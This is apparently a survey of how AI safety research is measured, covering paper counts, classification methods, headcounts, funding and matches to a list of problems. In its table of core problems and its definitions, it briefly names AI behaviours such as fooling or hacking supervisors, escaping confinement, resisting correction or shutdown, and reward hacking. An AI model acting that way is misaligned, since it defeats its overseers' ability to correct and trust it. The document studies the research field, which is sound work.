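| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
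| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The companies publish proportionally much less than the universities on medicine and misinformation. They publish about twice as much on accuracy, possibly because false answers make a product less useful. The two groups are close on most other topics, so the figures don't support a general claim that companies neglect deployment risks while universities attend to them.

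The search terms were also narrow. The ones listed for medicine are hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so the search could easily miss a study of how a chatbot advises patients. The 4 per cent is a share of all generative AI papers, including those that try to make models more capable, so it does not show a shortfall.

Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm the shift in emphasis that Delaney and colleagues found in their 2024 report. The agreement is limited because Delaney and colleagues excluded research on deployed systems from the start. But both studies find that companies concentrate on a few kinds of work on the model itself.

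Unpublished work is especially hard to account for here because the companies have detailed records of how people use their products. They may study persuasion or invented facts in those records every day without writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to users' experience. Their stronger argument is that outsiders can't check this work or learn from it. They propose giving approved researchers access to usage records, with privacy safeguards and some legal protection for the companies. That proposal makes sense even if the companies do far more internal research than their papers suggest, because the public would still not know what they had learned.

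They also found some evidence that generative AI publishing fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report that the company had begun to delay research releases to protect its competitive position. But output also fell noticeably at three of the six universities, so commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

### Judging publications by their titles

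Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to measure how much of a company's published research is about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (starting in 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (starting in 2021) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index (starting in 2023). He gave only the titles to a language model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company up to 2025.

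The estimated share of papers about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic by their recent output alone might rank them equally, despite Anthropic's reputation as the safety company. The uncertainty ranges for the companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't establish a ranking.

A reader of the cross-posted version pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program didn't search. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work to that blog over the years, the safety share on its main site would have fallen even if its research hadn't changed. Finke also suggested that product staff might have begun to write more posts.

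Another reader pointed out that the leading companies publish little of their research on making language models more capable. This inflates the safety share at every company, because the unpublished papers are missing from the total. The distortion also varies by company, since DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which makes its safety share look smaller by comparison. Finke replied that he would expect companies to publish successful results after about six months, but the reader thought they rarely release such work. If the reader is right, a better classifier wouldn't solve the problem.

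The title method also gives every item equal weight, so a short blog post counts as much as a paper that took a large team a year. Finke considers this the method's biggest fault. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint about paper counts in general. He compiled a list of companies' safety papers from 2023 and 2024 and planned to have safety researchers score them for quality, but he dropped the plan, largely because he expected trouble finding people to do the scoring.

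Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count by topic for 2025 or 2026. Finke's data run to the end of 2025 but don't separate safety research by topic, and Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 14 outputs under its Google DeepMind entry, but the reviewers selected these by hand and also listed company work under other agendas. The code and data from the 2024 report are public, so someone could apply the same rules to later papers. A new count would also need to include system cards, which companies release with a model to describe it and its safety tests, because a company's evaluations may appear there without a separate paper. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards.

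## Counting safety papers across conferences and journals

Conferences and journals publish work by researchers at any employer, so counting their papers can cover much more of the field than counting papers from three companies. But estimates of the field's size vary widely. Silva and Oduro class 6.4 per cent of the 2025 papers at ten conferences as AI safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, put the share at about 12 per cent for the same year, although the two sets of conferences overlap heavily. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University put safety at 2 per cent of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The researchers used different sources and methods, but much of the variation comes from how they define safety.

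### Three ways to select the papers

The simplest way to select papers is to search for keywords. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "delete". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, a technique called snowball sampling. This gave them 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383 after reading them.

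Keyword searches are imprecise because many safety terms, such as "alignment", have other meanings. Roytburg and Miller tested their list of 114 safety terms on papers they had labelled by hand. It matched 91 per cent of the safety papers, but also 41 per cent of the papers that weren't about safety, perhaps because it included general words such as "testing" and "validation". The 91 per cent is probably too high, since the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

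A language model can instead judge whether a paper's main topic is safety, given a definition of safety and the paper's title and abstract. Roytburg and Miller used a model as a second filter, after keywords for safety and ethics had cut 102,329 papers to 11,831. The model cut these to 6,442. Two people then judged 120 of the same papers themselves and agreed with the model on 91 and 94 per cent of them. However, papers with none of the keywords never reached the model. Silva and Oduro avoided this problem by having a model read every abstract.

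The third way is to start with known safety researchers and collect their co-authors' papers. This might turn up relevant work that uses unfamiliar vocabulary, but it favours well-connected researchers. Roytburg and Miller decided against collecting preprints this way because they wanted to measure how closely researchers are connected, and a sample built from connections would have distorted the result. They selected the papers first and then drew their co-authorship network, in which a line connects any two researchers who have written a paper together.

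For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added the papers of 35 safety labs and individual researchers to their earlier collection, bringing the total to 1,780 safety papers. Surveyors can use a list of labs and researchers to find preprints that the databases lack, but only those by people they already know of.

### How the definition changes the count

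In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs ETO, describes the field as research to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behaviour in AI systems. This broad definition could include a lot of ordinary engineering, such as work to stop a spam filter from hiding wanted emails.

ETO's counts are correspondingly large. Its Research Almanac lists 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, or 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 in a similar period. ETO's count is higher partly because it draws on hundreds of millions of articles in all subjects, as its *Still a drop in the bucket* explains. The Almanac is more useful for comparing countries. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found Chinese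 organisations less prominent in safety than in other AI research, but China's output of safety articles grew by 365 per cent from 2019 to 2024, compared with 66 per cent for the United States.

Comparing two classifications of the same papers is a fairer test of the definition's effect. Silva and Oduro rejected most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety, but accepted 81 per cent of those counted as ethics. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about what counts as safety.

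| Study | Where the papers came from | What counts as safety | Safety papers | Main gap claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Three databases, 1985–2019 | Technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy | No total given | Concrete policy proposals |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Two databases to November 2023, plus snowball sampling | Work motivated by a need for safe AI | 383 | Real-world tests of robots and other physical systems |
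| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Making advanced AI robust, reliable and well behaved | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics | Collaboration between safety and ethics |
| *Bridging the Gap* | The 2025 collection plus 35 labs and researchers, to July 2025 | As in the 2025 collection | 1,780 | Engagement between safety and ethics |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI conferences, 2022–2025 | Includes discrimination, harmful content, misuse and false information | Over 2,000 in 2025 | Loss of skills, and addiction |
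| Silva and Oduro | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI | 2,182 | Harm to Black communities |

A claimed gap can depend on how a survey defines safety. Suppose a study finds that a chatbot writes weaker job references for applicants with typically Black names. Chalkidis and Søgaard would count the study as safety because discrimination is one of their safety topics, while Silva and Oduro would count it as ethics. Silva and Oduro classify social bias in language models as ethics unless the researchers treat it mainly as a safety problem in advanced models, for example by testing a chatbot's guardrails. Under those rules, the same experiment could change category if the researchers rewrote the abstract.

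Silva and Oduro classed 1,778 papers as research on fairness and discrimination. The table below shows how counting all of these as safety research would affect two of the gaps they report.

| | Their definition | With fairness research added |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 3,960 |
| Papers that focus on race | 2 (0.1%) | Up to 254 (6%) |
| Papers on control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk | 28 (1.3%) | 28 (0.7%) |

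The wider definition largely removes the gap on race and makes the gap on catastrophic risk look almost twice as severe. A critic could therefore use the same papers to argue that safety research neglects discrimination or that it neglects catastrophe, depending on the definition they choose.

### What a search of peer-reviewed work misses

An early keyword count by Juric and colleagues shows that such counts can include many papers outside their subject. They reported rapid growth since 2015, driven mainly by research on interpretability and explanation. But the journal with the most technical papers in their count was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Much of the growth may therefore have come from applied machine learning research that aimed for explainable predictions.

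They also reported a severe lack of concrete policy proposals. A keyword count can't establish this, because it doesn't show whether a policy paper proposes anything concrete, and they acknowledged that they hadn't read all the papers. They were more careful about two small technical topics, interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) and reward hacking (when a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted). They suggested that these might look small because some organisations choose not to publish, and noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute withheld most of its work for security reasons.

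Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted their 383 papers by type of risk. The largest of their eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors in the data and unusual inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including work on corrigibility and existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and belongs with older kinds of safety engineering, such as aviation safety. The papers do show that many researchers treat everyday failures as a safety problem.

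It is weaker evidence of how common each kind of work is. A search for words beginning with "robust" will find a lot of research on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that safety research often appears first on preprint servers, and that the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are central to discussion of it in some communities. They left out the forums and included preprints only through snowball sampling. If researchers who worry about existential risk publish mostly in those places, this choice would make their work look rarer than it is.

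Leaving out preprints could exclude many papers. If the 2026 collection kept all 383 papers, almost four fifths of its 1,780 came from the added labs and researchers. But some of these additions are just newer, and *Bridging the Gap* doesn't give a separate figure for preprints. The search date also matters a great deal, since 85 per cent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro found are from 2024 or 2025, after the earlier review's search ended.

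Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because many authors post a paper online while a conference is considering it, so a surveyor who searches both preprints and conference proceedings can count it twice. Matching titles can catch these duplicates, but it's harder to decide how much weight to give an unreviewed paper.

### The 2026 study of ten conferences

Silva and Oduro studied 69,290 papers from four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning.

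Several rules settle borderline cases. Research on defending language models against hostile inputs counts as safety, but similar research on a narrow image classifier counts as reliability. Training methods that protect private data count as ethics, while attacks that extract private data from a language model count as safety. Interpretability counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent or reason, even if the researchers studied only a toy model. This last rule is rather generous, and interpretability was the largest safety topic.

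The model first assigned every paper to a class, favoring safety or ethics in unclear cases, which left 3,172 possible safety papers. A related model then reviewed these using much longer instructions and scored whether safety was a side note, an equal goal or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a side note and kept 2,182. The second model couldn't change a paper's class, so any safety paper classed as reliability in the first stage stayed out of the count.

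The two researchers tested the labels by running a model from another developer on samples of several hundred papers. With the samples weighted to represent the whole collection, the models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage and 85 per cent of the time at the second. One of the researchers then judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's own model on 96 of them (73 per cent).

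In the first stage, the researcher sided with the study's model in only 12 of 30 disagreements. In the other 18, the model had kept papers it should have dropped, though it could still drop them in the second stage. The larger weakness is that nobody compared a random sample of the labels with human judgements. As Silva and Oduro acknowledge, the check couldn't reveal papers that both models misread in the same way.

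These errors are unlikely to explain the growth in safety papers. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, and the steepest rise was from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4 per cent in 2024. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025. A few mistakes would matter much more in the smallest categories, some of which contain only one to three papers.

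Three topics make up 72 per cent of the safety papers: interpretability (35 per cent), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (19 per cent), and training models to behave as intended (18 per cent). Research on understanding models grew from 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 56 to 33 per cent because other safety topics grew faster.

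### The argument about race

Silva and Oduro collected these figures to support a political argument. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representative of all humanity. They argue that the prevailing definition of AI safety repeats this error by treating harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias. In their view, nobody can achieve safety while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed.

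The researchers stated in advance what they expected to find and which results would count against those expectations. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none name Black communities. The researchers concede that their definition partly guarantees a low number, so they also checked how all 254 papers that focus on race were worded and where they were published. Only three describe racial harm in safety terms, and 55 per cent appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5 per cent of all the papers.

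Their most persuasive evidence concerns the side effects of safety methods. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. The researchers behind these papers presented the results as ethics and published most of them at conferences that also accept safety papers. A safety researcher who reads only work labelled as safety could miss harm that safety methods cause.

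The counts don't establish the rest of Silva and Oduro's argument. They write that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake rather than on severity, but they didn't measure severity. They also trace the exclusion to the safety movement's intellectual roots in eugenics, a historical claim that counting abstracts can't confirm. A division of labour could produce similar numbers, because researchers who study discrimination have had specialist conferences since 2018, though that division could still be harmful.

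### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They labelled each researcher as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in the researcher's papers, and built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers. They report that 83 per cent of collaborations are within the same field. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which half of these researchers are mixed, and they don't explain how they treated collaborations with mixed authors.

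Their other measurements suggest a smaller divide. A chain of at most five collaborations connects 17 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with about 22 per cent expected by chance. But such a chain connects only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

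*Bridging the Gap* compares its 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main ethics conferences. It uses a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field and combines ideas from both. It classes 95.4 per cent as "disengagement", which it describes as a deliberate refusal to engage. That description goes too far, because a paper gets the lowest scores just for staying on its own subject. Someone who studies how blurred images affect a classifier has no obvious reason to discuss the ethics literature.

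Of the remaining 163 papers, 32 reject the other field's approach and 59 try to build on both. About 31 per cent of the papers that build on both deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers, but none deal with robustness to attack. The two fields seem to cooperate more easily on whose values an AI system should follow than on technical reliability.

### Studies of people and deployed systems

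The surveys agree more closely that safety researchers rarely study people. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and kinds of evidence each abstract mentions, and a paper could have several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Inspection of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
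| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 24 of the 2,182 safety papers study people, and about 17 use evidence from deployed systems. The definition of safety lowers these figures, because an audit of how a hiring system treats applicants would normally count as ethics. The choice of conferences probably lowers them too, since almost all the safety papers come from machine-learning and language conferences, while a third of the ethics papers come from specialist ethics conferences. Comparing safety and ethics papers from the same conferences would separate the effect of researchers' habits from the effect of where they publish.

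Even so, other surveys found similar patterns using different papers and definitions. Strauss and colleagues found that neither companies nor universities do much research on deployed systems. *Bridging the Gap* reports that safety research almost never uses methods that involve the affected people in design. Without such studies, researchers can't answer some safety questions, such as whether a human supervisor notices when an AI system is misleading them.

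Chalkidis and Søgaard found a more specific gap in research on deskilling, which is the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI, and on addiction to chatbots. Among about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, they found ten on cognitive or mental health. Two of these dealt with addiction and none with deskilling. They also found little attention to the subject in the technical documents of seven AI developers.

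Their keywords may have missed papers that use other terms, though probably not enough to change the picture at these conferences. But their review shows that such research exists elsewhere. They cite a study in a medical journal which found that after regular exposure to AI, doctors became worse at colonoscopies done without it, and a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users in which heavier users tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Many of the studies they cite rely on people's own reports at a single point in time, which weakens the evidence.

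Research on how to change the models fits more naturally at AI conferences, and the shortage of it there seems real. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest training chatbots to ask users questions that make them think, instead of always supplying a full answer. They tried a simple version on three example conversations, and the chatbot asked more questions. They didn't test whether this helps people keep their skills.

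## Counting people and money

A count of papers is a poor guide to how many people work on a problem, because some research produces far more papers per person. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists ten outputs for natural abstractions, a theory of how people and machines form concepts, and estimates that at most ten people work on it. For synthetic training data, it lists only eight outputs but estimates at least 50 people. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke similarly called his count of company papers accurate but doubted how closely it was related to what he wanted to measure.

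Counting staff or money avoids this problem, but outsiders rarely see payrolls or budgets. Surveyors instead look at team pages, ask researchers about their own groups, add up grants from public databases, or guess.

### Staff estimates for each agenda

The Shallow reviewers estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTE) were working on 63 of their 74 agendas in 2025. They don't explain on their *Methodology* page how they made the estimates. They left 11 agendas blank, including debate between AI systems. Many of the estimates are wide ranges. For 16 agendas, the top of the range is ten times the bottom, as with control (5 to 50) and chain-of-thought monitoring (10 to 100). The table below adds up the ranges, counting three estimates of "100+" as 100.

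| Heading | Agendas with an estimate | Blank | Sum of low ends | Sum of high ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 16 | 9 | 311 | 915 |
| White-box safety | 14 | 0 | 384 | 934 |
| Evals | 12 | 0 | 361 | 690 |
| Four smaller headings | 21 | 2 | 86 | 333 |
| Total | 63 | 11 | 1,142 | 2,872 |
| Total with post-training teams | | | 1,642 | 3,372 |

The smaller headings include multi-agent work, with 40 to 65 FTE, and theory, with 14 to 73.

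The real total for these agendas is unlikely to be close to 1,142 or 2,872, since almost every agenda would have to be at the same end of its range. But some errors don't cancel out across agendas. The blanks make the total too low, and people who appear under several agendas may make it too high. For example, the entries for "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability" begin with the same seven names, and both have an estimate of 30 to 60 FTE. If the reviewers counted the same people's full time in both entries, the total counts 30 to 60 FTE twice.

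The last row adds the teams at AI companies that refine models after their initial training. The reviewers put these at more than 500 FTE "in some sense", under the general heading of iterative alignment. This estimate probably covers six of the blank agendas, which come directly after it. Including the 500 raises the lower total by 44 per cent and the upper one by 17 per cent. It also lowers the share of every other area. Using the low end of each range, evaluations fall from 32 to 22 per cent of the field.

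Neither total is clearly right, because post-training teams work on products as well as safety, and the reviewers don't estimate how they divide their time. A reader comparing small research areas would do better to leave post-training out and say so.

For small groups, the best source is often someone in the group. The 2024 edition listed Alex Altair's agenda at 1 to 10 FTE. He replied that he would call it 2, averaged over the year, and added a fifth name to the list of people. An outsider who counted the five names would have estimated more than twice the actual effort. Ten agendas in the 2025 edition have the same range of 1 to 10. Together they add between 10 and 100 FTE to the total, but if each were like Altair's, they would add 20.

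### Staff lists of organisations

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese counted people by organisation. He listed 70 technical organisations, 68 of them still active, with about 620 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2025. He also listed 45 organisations that work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters, with 489 FTE. He found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's FTE by intuition after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

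His technical total is just over half the lowest sum from the Shallow review. One likely reason is that he counted staff at organisations known for AI safety, which left out many academics who work on it in ordinary university departments. Double counting in the review could also explain some of the difference.

Readers found that McAleese had counted too few people at some organisations and too many at others. Someone from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 FTE, not 10, and another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, not 30. McAleese had also listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed as a non-technical organisation, thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTE worked on the governance of highly advanced AI. Altair's group, by then called Dovetail Research,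 appears with 5 FTE. It may have grown since 2024, or McAleese may have counted its members as full-time.

His breakdown by topic is less reliable than his total, because he gave each organisation only one category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTE count as interpretability, although the company also has teams for control, evaluations and red-teaming. DeepMind's interpretability researchers count as miscellaneous. Moving Anthropic alone to another category would cut the list's interpretability total of 122 FTE by about a third.

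The list has only 85 technical FTE at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI combined. McAleese tried to count only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that many other employees might contribute some of their time. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which could hold a few hundred.

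### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted a curve to his data for 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTE grew by 21 per cent a year and the number of organisations by 24 per cent. This is close to the Shallow reviewers' estimate of about 20 per cent. But he had only current staff figures, so he assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. His data therefore show DeepMind with 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010. The total jumps from 56 to 108 in 2016 because he counts all the current staff of five groups that he dates to that year.

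A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic risks from AI, so the estimates for the early years may be too high, which would make growth look slower than it was. The list may also omit groups that closed long ago, which would make growth look faster. The growth rate is probably right to within a factor of two, but small differences between it and other growth rates mean little.

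In 2022 McAleese estimated the technical field at about 300 FTE, so his new figure suggests that it doubled in three years. Part of this increase comes from organisations he missed the first time. Another reader noticed that he had revised his 2016 figure from under 50 to over 100, and suggested that he might still be undercounting the current field by 50 to 100 per cent, which would put the true total between 930 and 1,240. McAleese replied that his new assumption about past staff had also raised the early figures, so the undercount may be smaller.

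No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to have appeared. Growth of 21 per cent a year would have brought the list to about 750 technical FTE by September 2026. The real increase could easily be larger, because funding grew very quickly that year.

### Adding up the grants

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and supporting new organisations).

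Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is a platform where people publish proposals and donors fund them. The bulletin's figures come from sources that vary widely in quality.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; the foundation hasn't published a list of its AI grants |
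| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target it has since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give in all its areas, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Its published recommendations |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
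| Six smaller funders | $17m | $98m | Mixed |
| Total | $566m | $1.85bn | |

Adding the rows counts some money twice, because some funders give to others that then make smaller grants. Manifund expects this to have little effect on the overall picture. The growth from 2025 to 2026 is less certain, because two funders have no figure for 2025 and the largest expected increases depend on plans. Even so, Coefficient Giving's figures alone show very rapid growth.

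Public grant databases can lag far behind a funder's decisions. Manifund found about $287 million of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants in two public lists, but Coefficient Giving reported committing $352 million in August alone. The lists lacked the funder's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Anyone relying on these lists would have missed most of that year's growth.

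The two 2025 figures for the foundation also differ. Manifund's $409 million counts everything in the two lists, while the foundation's $351 million covers only the three kinds of work it names. The lower figure is the better estimate of AI safety spending, though it still includes spending on things other than research.

### Why there is no reliable breakdown by research area

None of the large funders seems to publish totals for areas such as interpretability or control. The database behind Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* recorded each grant's title, recipient, amount and date, but put very different work under one label. A $5.4 million grant for AI governance at Oxford had the same label as $70,000 for improving a mathematics benchmark and $240,597 for work on chip export controls. Someone would have to read and classify the grants to divide the money by research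 area.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted 89 organisations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund into one or two causes each, after a brief look at their websites. AI received 86 per cent of the money, but this category is too broad to reveal a gap within AI safety. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of donations, tags individual grants, but an AI system assigned most of the tags and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Trace includes a lump sum for funds that don't report their grants. It itemises only 9 per cent of its estimate for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so the other 91 per cent can't be classified.

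Calls for proposals on a single topic give firmer figures, but they cover only a small part of the funding. In 2026 several funders jointly offered up to $10 million for multi-agent safety. A separate fund for corrigibility research planned to award at least $200,000 in grants and prizes. Its first grant round paid $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. These figures can't be used to compare the two topics' shares of the field's funding, because researchers on both topics also receive general grants.

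### What money adds to a headcount

Funding figures can reflect costs and plans that a headcount leaves out. McAleese listed Redwood Research, which works on control, at 10 FTE in 2025. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, which is more than $3.5 million a year for each of those 10 FTE. Redwood presumably plans to hire many more people, but Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations to budget for more computing power and higher salaries. If a field's funding triples, its number of researchers may therefore grow by much less.

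A large grant may take years to spend. Kairos, which supports university groups and new AI safety organisations, received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. If a surveyor counts the whole amount in the year it is announced, spending will seem to jump and then fall. The grant also pays for bringing people into the field, so counting it as research would overstate how much current research it supports.

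An area may receive little funding because nobody has had time to look for people to fund, rather than because funders consider it unimportant. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argues that donors have far more money than the few available advisers can direct to good projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The post has an obvious reason to stress the shortage, but the foundation also names staff time as its main constraint.

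Neither method captures what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Grant databases don't include what a company pays its own employees or spends on experiments run on its own computers. Staff lists are incomplete and don't show how much time product engineers spend on safety. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* puts safety teams at under 5 per cent of staff at each of five large companies, but gives no full-time-equivalent figures in the companies' own entries. It also cites DeepMind's 2024 spending of £1.3 billion, which covers all the company's work, excludes most of the computing for its Gemini models and doesn't list safety separately.

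FTE also becomes a weaker measure of the effort that goes into an area as AI systems do more of the research.

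## Comparing the work done with a list of what is needed

People surveying AI safety research have judged how much work an area needs by using one researcher's list of problems, a poll of specialists, and documents that large groups of researchers wrote together.

### Matching agendas to a list of problems

The totals below show how many agendas the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety matched to each of the thirteen problems on a list by David Dalrymple (davidad). They come from the review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025). A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people.

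| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Systems with very different goals may all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| An AI confined to a secure computer might escape | 8 |
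| A system with a goal has reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| A decisive intervention should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People can't bargain over values with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| A decisive intervention may require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| A decisive intervention may require plans too complex to understand | 0 |

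The reviewers made 128 matches, and 79 of them were to the top three problems, which are very general. Almost any research on training could help a model's goals carry over to new situations, and almost any research on monitoring could make supervisors harder to fool. A narrow problem, such as escape from a secure computer, would probably have fewer matches even if it got all the attention it needed.

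The problems with totals of one and zero both concern a "pivotal process", a course of action enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. Davidad (2023) wrote *A list of core AI safety problems* to show how his plan, Safeguarded AI, would solve each problem. In this plan, people write a formal description of the catastrophes they want to avoid. A powerful AI inside a secure computer then searches for a course of action, and software checks a proof that this course of action is very unlikely to cause such a catastrophe. Anyone who relies on an AI's plan in this way has to worry that people won't understand it. But a researcher who expects to make AI safe through many small improvements doesn't face this problem, and has no reason to treat the zero as a gap.

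The zero is doubtful even for someone who shares davidad's view. He proposes that people check the formal description while software checks the plan. The 2025 review includes an agenda on this kind of guarantee, which the reviewers could reasonably have matched to the problem.

The survey left out policy research, which probably lowered other totals. To stop someone else from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first, davidad proposes worldwide limits on computing power and a monitoring system to enforce them. A decisive intervention may require dangerous capabilities, and to address that problem he proposes international agreement on what the intervention should achieve. Both proposals mainly concern policy, so the totals of three and one are a poor measure of how many people work on these problems.

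A problem on the list may not need more agendas. Davidad thinks a built-in timer could replace the shutdown button, so that people regularly get a chance to change course. Six agendas on resistance to shutdown may be enough if he is right, but too few if he is wrong, even if all six are large. He doesn't estimate how much work any of the problems needs.

### Asking specialists to score research areas

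O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists for judgements that come closer to such an estimate. They invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors of papers that the team had chosen as examples of each area. The 53 who took part did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They picked the broad categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

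- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The team multiplied each area's average ratings for importance and tractability to get a score out of 25. For example, nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Their ratings averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, giving a score of 19.7. The table shows the top six areas and three lower ones, with the number of raters in brackets.

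| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
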